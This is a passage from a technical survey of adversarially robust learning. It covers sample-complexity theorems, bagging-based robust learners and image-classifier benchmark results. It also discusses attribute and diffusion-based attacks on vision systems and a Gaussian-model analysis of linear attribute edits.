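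*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds without tolerance as exponential in v. It gave simpler tolerant learners that are almost proper. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, a fully proper learner can fail even with tolerance and v = 1.

### Bagging

In August 2026, Montasser removed v*, |U| and D from the number of examples altogether. The learner uses bagging, a technique from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. For each voter it picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on them. With about v* + log(1/δ) voters, the majority vote reaches robust error α in the realizable case from order

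(v + log(1/δ)) / α

examples. This is the rate for standard learning, so no bound that covers every map can be lower by more than a constant factor.

The proof works by exchanging two steps. If the learner runs RERM first and the adversary then looks for a bad perturbation, the adversary may succeed on a constant fraction of examples however large n is, as with the private points. But if the adversary has to commit to a perturbation z before the learner draws its training set, then for most examples even the best z fools only a small fraction of the possible RERM outputs. A majority vote puts the adversary in the second situation, because fooling a few voters doesn't change the outcome.

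Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same bound a few weeks later, with a proof that uses little more than counting. Their learner runs RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the training set and takes the majority vote. They call it binomial bagging because a subset chosen uniformly at random keeps each example with probability one half.

### The proof that at most 60v examples fail

Suppose some member of H makes no robust errors on a set of n examples. Let q be the number of these examples on which the vote makes a robust error when it is held using only the other n − 1. The claim is that q is at most 60v, whatever n is.

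For each failing example, U(xᵢ) contains at least one input that the vote misclassifies. We pick one such input, zᵢ, as the witness for example i and ignore the rest of U(xᵢ) from here on.

The vote without example i combines the classifiers trained on the 2^(n−1) subsets that omit i. At least half of these classifiers, and so at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ, must be wrong at the witness zᵢ. Every classifier trained on a subset that contains example i is correct at zᵢ, because RERM returns a classifier with no robust errors on its own subset and zᵢ is an allowed perturbation of xᵢ.

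So the classifier from a random subset is wrong, on average, at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. Since no classifier is wrong at more than q witnesses, at least 1/16 of the subsets must give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more.

Sauer's lemma now limits how varied these classifiers can be. If q is larger than v, the members of H can label the q witnesses in at most (eq/v)^v ways. Sort the error-prone subsets into groups according to which witnesses their classifiers get wrong. There are at least 2ⁿ/16 such subsets and at most (eq/v)^v groups, so some group contains at least 2ⁿ/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets. All the classifiers in this group are wrong at the same q/5 or more witnesses, so all the subsets omit the same q/5 or more examples. But at most 2^(n−q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

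2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q, and the right side only as a power of q. At q = 60v, the left side is 4,096^v and the right side is about 16 × 163^v, which is smaller for every v ≥ 1. The gap widens as q increases, so q cannot exceed 60v.

We can turn this into a statement about fresh data by drawing n + 1 examples and treating one of them as fresh. Each example is equally likely to be the one left out, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on n examples is at most 60v/(n + 1). This bound guarantees an expected error of at most 1% with about 6,000v examples. The constant is loose, but the dependence on v and n is the best possible. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, then take a majority of those votes.

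The proof uses the perturbation map only to pick one witness per example, so neither the size nor the shape of U(x) affects the bound. This would not work for a single run of RERM, because the inputs where its predictor fails can change whenever the training set changes, leaving no fixed list of q inputs to which Sauer's lemma could apply. The vote, however, fails at zᵢ only if half the voters fail there. With U(x) = {x}, the argument is also a short new proof of the optimal bound for standard learning.

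### When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic case, RERM may make robust errors on the examples it was trained on, so a subset that contains example i can also produce an error at zᵢ. A simple majority is then too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of voters that answer +1 as a score, average the scores from several lengths of training set, and use held-out examples to choose the cut-off above which the learner answers +1. If R is the robust error of the best member of H, the learner's robust error exceeds R by at most a constant times

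√(R(v + log(1/δ))/n) + (v + log(1/δ))/n.

For R = 0, this is the realizable rate. For larger R, it means that order (v + log(1/δ))/α² examples are enough, again as in standard learning. Montasser also gives an agnostic bound, with an extra factor of log² n on the term containing v.

The guarantee is only relative to R. If the adversary can make two classes indistinguishable, R is 50%, and a learner with error close to 50% meets the guarantee.

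Binomial bagging can also give a proper learner if the projection number of H is finite. This is the smallest number p ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of members of H, some single member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/p of them dissent. The learner can then replace the vote with that member, and Hanneke and Shaeiri show that order (p·v·log p + log(1/δ))/α examples are enough in the realizable case. The class on which all proper learners fail has no finite p, because a large collection of classifiers with private points votes +1 near the data with almost no dissent, but no member of the class answers +1 at all those points.

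### The number of training runs

Exact binomial bagging requires 2ⁿ runs of RERM, but a random selection of the subsets is enough. For each length of training set, the number of runs is of order v*, the dual VC dimension, plus a logarithmic term. So v* now affects the amount of computation instead of the number of examples. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting has to pick its voters in sequence.

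Montasser proved that the dependence on v* is sometimes unavoidable. For every v, there is a family of classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 such that any learner limited to v* − 1 calls to RERM has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on at least one of the classes, however many examples it has. When v is 10, for example, 2,046 calls are not enough. In standard learning, by contrast, a majority vote over three runs of ordinary error minimization achieves the optimal rate.

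In this construction, if RERM has returned fewer than v* classifiers, there are two inputs, one positive and one negative, to which each returned classifier gives the same label. However the learner combines these classifiers, on a fresh part of the input space it still has to guess which of the two inputs is positive.

This limit applies to learners that can access H only through RERM. It does not apply to learners that know H directly or to classes with a small v*, such as halfspaces. The proofs also assume an exact RERM, which adversarial training does not provide.

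### Why the gap for Gaussian clusters remains

The 2026 theorems are compatible with the extra factor of order √d for two Gaussian clusters, because the theorems concern only the hardest distributions. For halfspaces on the colour image, at a target error of 1%, the formula (v + log(1/δ))/α gives about 20 million examples, ignoring the constant. The clusters need far fewer than that with or without an adversary, so the theorems place no useful limit on the ratio between the number of examples needed with an adversary and the number needed without one.

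The theorems rule out any distribution on which robust learning of halfspaces needs, say, v² examples. They do not show that bagging is the best method for the clusters.

### The cost for one particular map

The bound with v has to hold for every U. For a particular U, the number of training examples needed can be much smaller, even if v is infinite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give two such cases. In the first, the adversary can turn any input into any other, so a robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere, and one training example is enough to learn that answer, even if H contains every possible classifier. In the second, H consists of halfspaces through the origin in infinitely many dimensions, and the adversary can change all but s of the coordinates arbitrarily. The learner can ignore those coordinates and learn a halfspace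 in the remaining s dimensions, so the number of training examples needed grows with s.

To find the right measure for each pair of H and U, they defined a graph. Each vertex is a set of n labelled examples on which some member of H has no robust errors. An edge joins two vertices if the sets agree on all but one example, the two remaining examples have opposite labels, and some input z is an allowed perturbation of both. A learner that has seen the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z can't tell which of the two originals it came from. Any rule for labelling z directs the edge towards the vertex for which the label is correct, and the differing example counts as a mistake for the other vertex.

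Their dimension, written D_U here, is the largest n for which every way of directing the edges of some finite part of this graph leaves a vertex with at least n/3 mistakes. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is at least of order D_U/α and, apart from the usual term for δ, at most a factor of log²(D_U/α) larger. The same graph gives a nearly optimal learner. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected error is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

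This learner uses the whole map, while adversarial training uses only the perturbations of the training examples. Montasser and colleagues showed that this difference can determine whether robust learning succeeds. Their example has infinitely many columns, each with a positive point at the top, a negative point at the bottom and a third point in the middle. In each column, the adversary can reach the middle from only one of the two ends, chosen by a coin flip. Someone who knows the map can label every middle point correctly without any data. A learner that has access to the map only at its training examples has to guess in all the other columns, and for some outcome of the coin flips its robust error is at least 1/6. H can label the middle points in every possible way, so v is infinite. The 2026 theorems, whose learners also have access to U only at the training examples, therefore do not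 apply.

The dimension D_U is hard to compute because the graph can be infinite. Its inventors conjectured in 2022 that it is at most a constant times v, and Montasser proved this in 2026. The inventors also proposed a simpler quantity, the largest n for which the graph has a finite subgraph where every vertex has an edge for each of its n examples. This quantity doesn't require directing the edges, and it equals v when there is no adversary. It is still not known whether it determines the number of examples needed for every H and U, and Hanneke and Shaeiri name this as a natural next problem.

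### Fewer labels for the same number of images

For a fixed map, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) found in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that the number of examples that need labels depends on v_U, the size of the largest set of inputs whose entire perturbation sets H can label in every possible way, with one label per set. This dimension is never larger than v. For linear classifiers on images scaled to length at most 1, and an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, v_U is about 100 however many pixels there are, while v is d + 1.

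Their learner first treats a classifier as wrong at any x where its prediction varies within U(x), which reduces the VC dimension of the class from v to v_U. Up to logarithmic factors, v_U/α labelled examples are enough to find a classifier with low standard error, though not necessarily low robust error. The learner then uses this classifier to label a large set of unlabelled images and runs an agnostic robust learner on them. If each source of error contributes at most α/3, the final robust error is at most α.

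The unlabelled set has to be about as large as the labelled set a robust learner would otherwise need. In 2022 the best general bound on this size was of order v·v*/α. Using the agnostic learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri in the second stage reduces it to order v/α. Carmon and colleagues had shown a similar reduction in labelled data for Gaussian clusters, but here it holds for any distribution on which some member of H is perfectly robust.

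If the best member has robust error R > 0, the two-stage learner guarantees a robust error of 3R + α with about v_U/α² labels. Guaranteeing R + α requires a number of labels at least of order 1/α² times the robust shattering dimension, even with unlimited unlabelled data. This dimension lies between v_U and v and can be far larger than v_U. Attias and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no learner with only about v_U labels can guarantee a factor below 3/2 in front of R. They left open where between 3/2 and 3 the best factor lies.

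## What image experiments show about data and robustness

The bounds so far hold for the worst possible distribution or for invented ones such as Gaussian clusters. To study photographs, researchers train a classifier, attack it and record its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly under attack. This figure doesn't determine the sample complexity. The attack may miss a harmful perturbation, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured one. The figure also describes only one learner, so a low value doesn't prove that every learner would need more images.

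### Shrinking the training set

Schmidt and colleagues ran their experiments on three collections of small images: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of digits on house numbers. They trained networks on random subsets of each training set, with each subset containing all the smaller ones. For each subset size and each ε at test time, they kept the best accuracy across all their network sizes and training settings.

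On all three datasets, models needed many more images to reach a given accuracy with a pixel adversary than without one. This comparison is imperfect because an adversary may make some images ambiguous, in which case no amount of data would raise robust accuracy to the level of standard accuracy. SVHN partly avoids this problem because it is large enough to show where each accuracy curve levels off. On SVHN, standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

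A network trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set learned to classify every training image correctly, even under attack. On new images, its standard accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, the best published figure in 2018. This gap in robust accuracy between training images and new ones is a form of robust overfitting. It was surprising because well-tuned networks of this type rarely overfit much in standard learning. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test images.

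They also used MNIST to test their Bernoulli model's prediction that rounding pixels reduces the data needed for robustness. They replaced the network's first layer with two fixed filters, one of which outputs zero for any pixel value up to ε, so its output for a black pixel is the same before and after the attack. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, it came close to the best known robustness even with ordinary training. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take all values between black and white.

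### The same network with more images

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. For CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack.

Carmon and colleagues, who proved that self-training works for Gaussian clusters, also tried it on CIFAR-10. With 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs, they reached 59.53%, when the best methods without extra data were at about 53%. Comparisons like this usually mix the effect of data with that of a different network or training method. Four entries in RobustBench reduce the problem because they all use the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

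| Year | Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two results from 2020 come from one paper, so the gain of nearly 9 points between them is good evidence that more photographs help. The later rows also involve changes in training. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images for each of its 100 classes, robust accuracy with this architecture rose similarly, from 30.03% without extra images to 36.88% with extra photographs and 42.66% with generated ones.

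Generated images, unlike new photographs, are not fresh draws from the true distribution. A generator trained on 50,000 photographs can produce any number of images, but they contain no information about the world beyond what those photographs and the generator's design provide. If the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, the learner as a whole, generator included, still has n = 50,000. The rise from 57% to 71% therefore shows that earlier learners left much of the information in the training set unused.

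Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. This may well have been true for the networks and training methods of the time. But its 50,000 photographs are evidently enough for a robust accuracy of about 71% under AutoAttack, so the 47% from 2018 reflects the limits of those learners more than the minimum data that any learner would need.

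New photographs can still be more useful than generated images. Of two 2021 entries with the same architecture and image augmentation, the one with extra photographs reached 66.56% and the one with generated images reached 64.20%.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the limits of this approach. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so a larger n meant more distinct images. They also varied image quality by using several generators and running some for fewer steps.

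They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

loss = A/Pˢ + B/nᵗ + E,

where P is the number of parameters and A, s and t are constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images. Increasing P and n shrinks the first two terms but leaves E. For one of their best generators E was 0.56, and for a hypothetical perfect generator it was 0.48. Under this formula, even unlimited images from an imperfect generator can't fully replace real ones. Quality also affects how best to spend a larger computing budget. With good images, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

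The fitted formula also indicated that earlier networks were too large and their training sets too small. A network less than a third the size of the 2023 entry in the table reached 71.59% with the same computation by training on more images. The study's best network trained on 500 million samples, which included 300 million distinct generated images and repeated copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 73.71%, the highest figure in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, whose newest entries date from 2024. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

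According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members labelled these images. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognizable example of the labelled class, such as a horse, and that some of these clearly showed a different class. Without these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

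The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is suggestive but not strong evidence. One extrapolates from networks that score below 74%, and the other depends on three people who worked on the project. The attack also targeted the network, and people might do worse on images made to fool them. Still, if some attacked images really do lose their correct label, the problem is agnostic instead of realizable, and more data can't bring the robust error to zero.

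### ImageNet and fog

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution than CIFAR-10. The usual pixel adversary on ImageNet has a radius of 4/255, half that used on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench, accuracy against this adversary rises from 29.22% for a 2019 network to 59.68% for the top entry, a Swin-L transformer with 78.62% standard accuracy. A Swin-L from 2023 had already reached 59.56%. RobustBench has no ImageNet entries later than 2024, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still used the 2023 Swin-L as one of its four main robust classifiers.

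All four were adversarially trained on ImageNet itself. The strongest trained for 300 passes through the data, with heavy augmentation. Much of the doubling since 2019 therefore comes from better architectures and longer training, so it can't be used to estimate how much additional photographs would help.

Robustness to pixel changes doesn't reliably protect against other changes, such as bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Carmon and colleagues had trained the last of these with 500,000 extra photographs. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. But the result shows that data gathered for one perturbation map may be of little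 use for another.

### Searching a face editor for bad settings

Joshi and colleagues built their attribute attacks on two existing image generators. A Fader Network has an encoder, which turns a photograph into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a photograph. During training, another network learns to predict an attribute, such as glasses, from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The decoder therefore has to get the attribute from a separate number. Changing that number adds or removes glasses and leaves most of the face unchanged. AttGAN also uses an encoder and decoder, but it trains with a classifier that checks whether the intended attribute has changed.

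The attack starts from a photograph x and its attribute vector a. It generates G(x, a), passes the result to the classifier and computes a loss from the gap between the scores for the right and wrong labels. Backpropagation through both the classifier and the generator shows how a small change in each attribute would affect the loss, and the attack adjusts a accordingly. It repeats these steps until the classifier gives the wrong answer or the attack reaches its limit on attempts. Each attribute is kept between −3 and 3 for Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 for AttGAN.

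The main target was a small convolutional network trained to classify people as men or women using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs. The table gives its accuracy on the 500 test images after the attack and after the worst of ten random attribute settings.

| Generator | Attributes the adversary may change | After the attack | After ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
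| Fader Network | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Chain of Fader Networks | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Chain of Fader Networks | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
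| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues concluded that attacks become more effective as the number of attributes grows. The first six rows fit this, but the generator also changes with the number of attributes. The inventors of Fader Networks trained the single-attribute networks, while Joshi and colleagues trained the three-attribute ones. Editing glasses, age and nose shape in turn left the classifier with 18% accuracy, compared with 14% after a nose edit alone. An adversary can always leave the extra attributes unchanged, so adding them can't weaken the strongest possible attack if the editor stays fixed. The difference must come from the search or from the way the chain of edits redraws the face.

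The AttGAN rows show that the search can fail. With five attributes, ten random settings lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the optimized attack did, so the true robust accuracy is at most 32.8%. It can't be higher with six attributes, because the adversary can leave the sixth, eyebrows, unchanged, yet both methods left accuracy at about 40%.

Part of the damage may also come from the generators, which redraw the whole face even when they change only one attribute. Joshi and colleagues argued that this matters little because the classifier was right about most randomly edited images. Their argument is fair for the six rows with a single Fader Network, where accuracy stayed above 80%. It is much weaker for the first chain and AttGAN, and they noted that chains produce less sharp images.

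How much harm an editor can do depends on the label the classifier predicts as well as on k. Joshi and colleagues attacked a second network, with the same architecture, that classified faces by age. A nose edit left it with 48% accuracy, compared with 14% for the first network. An edit of glasses, chubbiness and pale skin left it with 12%, compared with 3% for the first.

One artificial experiment varied k on its own. The data came from ten Gaussian clusters centred on MNIST digits, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, and a small network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The adversary could add any combination of k fixed patterns. Accuracy fell as k increased. An adversary that rescaled the image along the same k directions reduced accuracy less, so the form of the edit matters as well as the number of attributes.

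### How large the edits are in pixels

To cover semantic edits, the existing theory would need an l-infinity radius much larger than usual. Joshi and colleagues found that the largest pixel change in their attacks with several attributes was ε = 1.74. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this is 87% of the distance from black to white and about 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, which is 0.063 on the same scale.

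When ε is 1 or more, a pixel adversary can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, so robust learning fails however many examples there are. The attribute edits move images just as far from the original, but they are a tiny fraction of the changes a pixel adversary can make, and most of them leave a recognizable face.

Joshi and colleagues also ran standard pixel attacks at this radius. The strongest, by Carlini and Wagner, reduced accuracy to 0%. Projected gradient descent, which adversarial training normally uses, reduced it to 26.2%, and a single-step gradient attack reduced it to 91.6%. The last figure can't be the true robust accuracy, because the grey image alone is enough to fool the classifier on one whole class. As with AttGAN, high accuracy after an attack can just mean that the search was poor.

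### Attacks built on diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have since made more realistic edits possible. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used one to attack a system that maps the road from a self-driving car's cameras, in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. Their method, MIRAGE, looks for shadows, wet surfaces and similar changes that mislead the system. It starts from the diffusion model's internal code for the real scene so the new images show the same place. It also uses the true road layout as an input to keep the lanes in position. Another model, which compares images with text, steers the search towards a named change such as a wet road.

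MIRAGE made the system miss 57.7% of the road boundaries it would otherwise have detected. A pixel attack with full access to the system hid 72%, but simple defences worked much better against it. Wang and colleagues tried image compression, a filter that smooths out isolated pixels, and cleaning by a diffusion model. These recovered 54% to 81% of the boundaries hidden by the pixel attack, but only 19% to 36% of those hidden by MIRAGE. The team also chalked rough outlines of some MIRAGE patterns onto a closed road, and the system made errors of the intended kind.

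The experiment shows that realistic edits can get past defences designed for pixel noise. It doesn't show how much data a robust system would need, because all three defences process the input image and leave the training set unchanged. MIRAGE also searches the diffusion model's internal representation, which has far more dimensions than a short list of named attributes. The text only guides this search, so a prompt like "wet road" doesn't reduce it to one dimension (k = 1).

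An attack can use an image generator without making semantic edits. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changed an image's code in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but penalized any pixel change larger than 16/255. This produced a smooth pixel perturbation, so the result belongs with the experiments on small pixel changes. The result is strong: attacking a ResNet-50 directly produced images that fooled nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average.

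### Training-set size and robustness to edits

The closest counterpart to the pixel curves comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 existing networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests included geometric masks, altered objects, artistic styles, and corruptions such as blur. For each network, they recorded the share of correctly classified images that became wrong after the change. On average this share followed

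55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ n

percent, where n is the number of training images. It falls from about 36% at the small end to 23% at the large end, so 18,000 times as many images bought a reduction of 13 percentage points.

Network size may explain part of even that modest effect, because networks with more training data also tended to be larger. Having ten times as many parameters was associated with a reduction of 13.4 points. The best network, from the DINOv2 family, failed on 10.3% of the images, and networks with about 155 times as much training data did no better. However, among networks with the same CLIP architecture, those with larger training sets were almost always more robust, which is the best sign in the study that data has an effect of its own.

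Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50 networks further on images with geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks with new colours, so extra data may help only if it covers the kinds of variation the adversary will use.

None of these tests searches for the worst alteration of each image, and such a search made a large difference for most of the face edits. But the face experiments don't vary the number of training images. Joshi and colleagues trained each classifier on 70% of the CelebA photographs and did not train it to resist edits.

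An undefended classifier's low accuracy is weak evidence of how much data robustness would take. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy also falls to 0.00% under a pixel attack, but adversarial training on the same 50,000 photographs raises it above 50%. The corresponding experiment for attributes would train classifiers against edits on nested subsets of CelebA, keep the editor and the search fixed, and plot robust accuracy against n for several values of k. The attribute studies described here don't run this experiment, so they can't show whether robustness to three attributes takes fewer photographs than robustness to thousands of pixels.

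## Linear attribute edits in the Gaussian model

No experiment described so far varies both the number of attributes and the number of training images, but we can calculate how they are related for a simplified editor in the two-cluster Gaussian model. An image x with label y is again yθ plus noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and θ has length √d. The editor controls k attributes, each of which adds a multiple of its own fixed pattern to the image. A glasses attribute would therefore darken the same pixels by the same amounts in every photograph, whereas a real generator positions the glasses according to where the eyes are. The linear editor still keeps the main difference from a pixel attack, which is that the adversary chooses k numbers instead of d, and each can change the whole image.

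### The 2019 error bound

Joshi and colleagues made the k patterns the columns of a matrix U, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others. They wrote an edited image as x + UUᵀδ, where δ is any vector of d numbers, and required that no pixel change by more than ε. Here a = Uᵀδ denotes the k attribute values, so the edited image is x + Ua and δ can denote the failure probability.

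The classifier labels x by the sign of ŵ·x, where the template ŵ has length 1. Their theorem bounds its robust error by

exp( −(ŵ·θ − k‖U‖‖ŵᵀU‖ε)² / (2σ²) ),

as long as the difference inside the brackets is not negative. The term ŵ·θ is the average score of an unaltered image, counted as positive when the answer is right. The other term limits how far an edit can lower that score. The vector ŵᵀU lists how strongly the template responds to each of the k patterns, and ‖ŵᵀU‖ is the largest of these responses in absolute value. To find ‖U‖, take every image with pixel values between −1 and 1, measure how much of each pattern it contains, and add up the absolute amounts. The largest total is ‖U‖.

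The proof starts from the fact that an edit can cause an error only if it lowers the score by at least the image's margin. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the absolute attribute values add up to at most ‖U‖ε. Joshi and colleagues relaxed this limit by letting every attribute reach ‖U‖ε at once, which can lower the score by at most k‖U‖‖ŵᵀU‖ε. A Gaussian tail bound from Schmidt and colleagues then gives the exponential.

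The relaxation adds an unnecessary factor of k to the proof. If the absolute values sum to at most ‖U‖ε, the score can fall by at most that total times the largest response, or ‖U‖‖ŵᵀU‖ε.

The corresponding bound for pixel attacks subtracts up to ε√d. Joshi and colleagues said that their bound replaces √d with √k, although their theorem contains k, not √k. They concluded that the error depends on the number of attributes rather than the much larger number of pixels.

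### How the pixels get back into the bound

The case k = 1 is enough to test this. Suppose every entry of ŵ is 1/√d or −1/√d, and the editor's only pattern is ŵ. The template's response to the pattern is 1. An image whose pixels are all 1 or −1, with the same signs as ŵ, equals √d times the pattern, so ‖U‖ = √d. The theorem then subtracts ε√d, which is the most a pixel attack of size ε can lower this template's response.

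This doesn't come from a loose proof, because an adversary who sets the attribute to −ε√d moves every pixel of a positive image by ε in the most harmful direction. In the colour image of the earlier examples, with d = 196,608 and ε = 1/4, changing this one attribute lowers the score of a perfect template, ŵ = θ/√d, by 111 from an average of 443.

A different single attribute does no damage if its pattern is at right angles to ŵ, because the subtracted term is then zero. If the pattern is one pixel, the term is ε/√d, or less than 0.001. So an edit with k = 1 can cause anything from no loss to the loss from a full pixel attack, and the dimension d enters through ‖U‖.

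A simpler bound makes the role of alignment clearer. An edit that moves no pixel by more than ε has length at most ε√d, and it can only affect the part of ŵ that lies in the subspace of edits. The score therefore falls by at most

ε√d · c,

where c is the length of that part, which is also the cosine of the angle between ŵ and the subspace. If the subspace has a random orientation, c is about √(k/d) and the bound is about ε√k. This is the dependence on k that Joshi and colleagues described. Their appendix even calls U a random matrix, but the proof never uses randomness, and the theorem covers every U. Their description is right for a typical subspace and wrong for one that contains the template.

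The theorem can also fail to give a guarantee when the edits leave most of the score intact. Suppose the editor has three patterns, ŵ and two others with entries ±1/√d, and all eight combinations of signs are equally common among the pixels. Then ‖U‖ is 1.5√d and the theorem subtracts 4.5ε√d. At ε = 1/4 this is more than the score of a perfect template, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the edits can remove at most a quarter of that score.

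Tanner and colleagues separate these effects with two measures. The usefulness of a linear feature is the average product of its value and the label, and its robustness is the same average after the worst allowed perturbation. Here, the number k determines neither the usefulness of the template's score, which is ŵ·θ, nor its robustness, which is what remains after the strongest edit.

### From a given template to a number of examples

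The theorem takes ŵ as given. To find how many training examples are needed, we must know how the edits affect a template learned from n noisy images. We derive the sample bounds in the rest of this section from published results, mainly the concentration bounds and lower-bound proof of Schmidt and colleagues and the formulas for optimal classifiers in Bhagoji and colleagues and Dan and colleagues. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues suggested other perturbation sets, including lower-dimensional ones such as small rotations and translations, as a direction for future work.

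Let K be the set of vectors that the adversary may add to an image. It is convex and symmetric about the origin. Let h(w) be the largest value of w·v for any v in K, which is the most that an edit can take off the score of a template w. Before the attack, the score multiplied by the label has mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. The robust error is therefore exactly

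Φ( −(w·θ − h(w)) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A robust error of 1% requires the average score left after the attack to be 2.33 times the noise in the score.

The number of examples needed depends on when the adversary's directions become fixed, whether the learner knows them and how much of θ they contain. The last column of the table gives values for the colour image with σ = 13.8, ε = 1/4 and, unless another k is shown, k = 3 attributes.

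| Edits the adversary can make | Order of n for a small robust error | Colour image, 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| In a subspace fixed before training and unknown to the learner, with pixel changes up to ε | max(1, ε²k/√d) | 2 |
| Of any size, in a known subspace that contains at most half of ‖θ‖² | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| In a known subspace that contains all of θ, with each attribute changing by up to a fraction ε of its typical signal | ε²√k, up to log k | 5 for k = 10,000 and σ = 29 |
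| Along one direction computed from the training data, with pixel changes up to ε | ε²√d, up to log d | 10 |
| Any set that contains θ | No n is enough | None |

The orders hold when σ is a small enough constant times d^(1/4), or times √d/k^(1/4) in the row where the subspace contains all of θ. The counts of 5 and 10 are for the best possible learner, averaged over random patterns θ. The others are for the simple learner that averages its training images.

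### A subspace fixed before training

Suppose the learner has no information about the k patterns and averages yx over its n examples, as it would without an adversary. Its template is then w = θ + g, where g is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each pixel. An edit lowers the score by at most h(θ) + h(g), so we can bound the two terms separately.

The loss from the signal, h(θ), is at most ε(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), which is at most εd. More data can't reduce this loss, but when ε is at most 1/4, at least three quarters of the average score of d remains.

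The loss from the noise, h(g), depends on k. Only the part of g inside the subspace matters. Since the noise is equally strong in all d directions, this part has length about σ√(k/n). An edit has length at most ε√d, so the noise adds at most about

ε√(dk) · σ/√n

to the loss. For k = d, this is the term εdσ/√n that determined the number of examples for pixel attacks. It falls to a quarter of the signal once n reaches 16ε²kσ²/d, which is of order ε²k/√d because σ² is of order √d. As the learner needs at least one example in any case, order max(1, ε²k/√d) is enough.

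The derivation assumes that the subspace is independent of the training noise. The subspace can still depend on θ, so the adversary may know the true pattern and even include it among the attributes.

With three attributes and one training image, noise in the template lowers the colour image's score by about 2,650 points, compared with an average score of 197,000. By the concentration bound of Schmidt and colleagues, there is at most a 1% chance that the noise lowers the score by more than about 7,300 points. A pixel adversary could lower the same template's score by 540,000 points.

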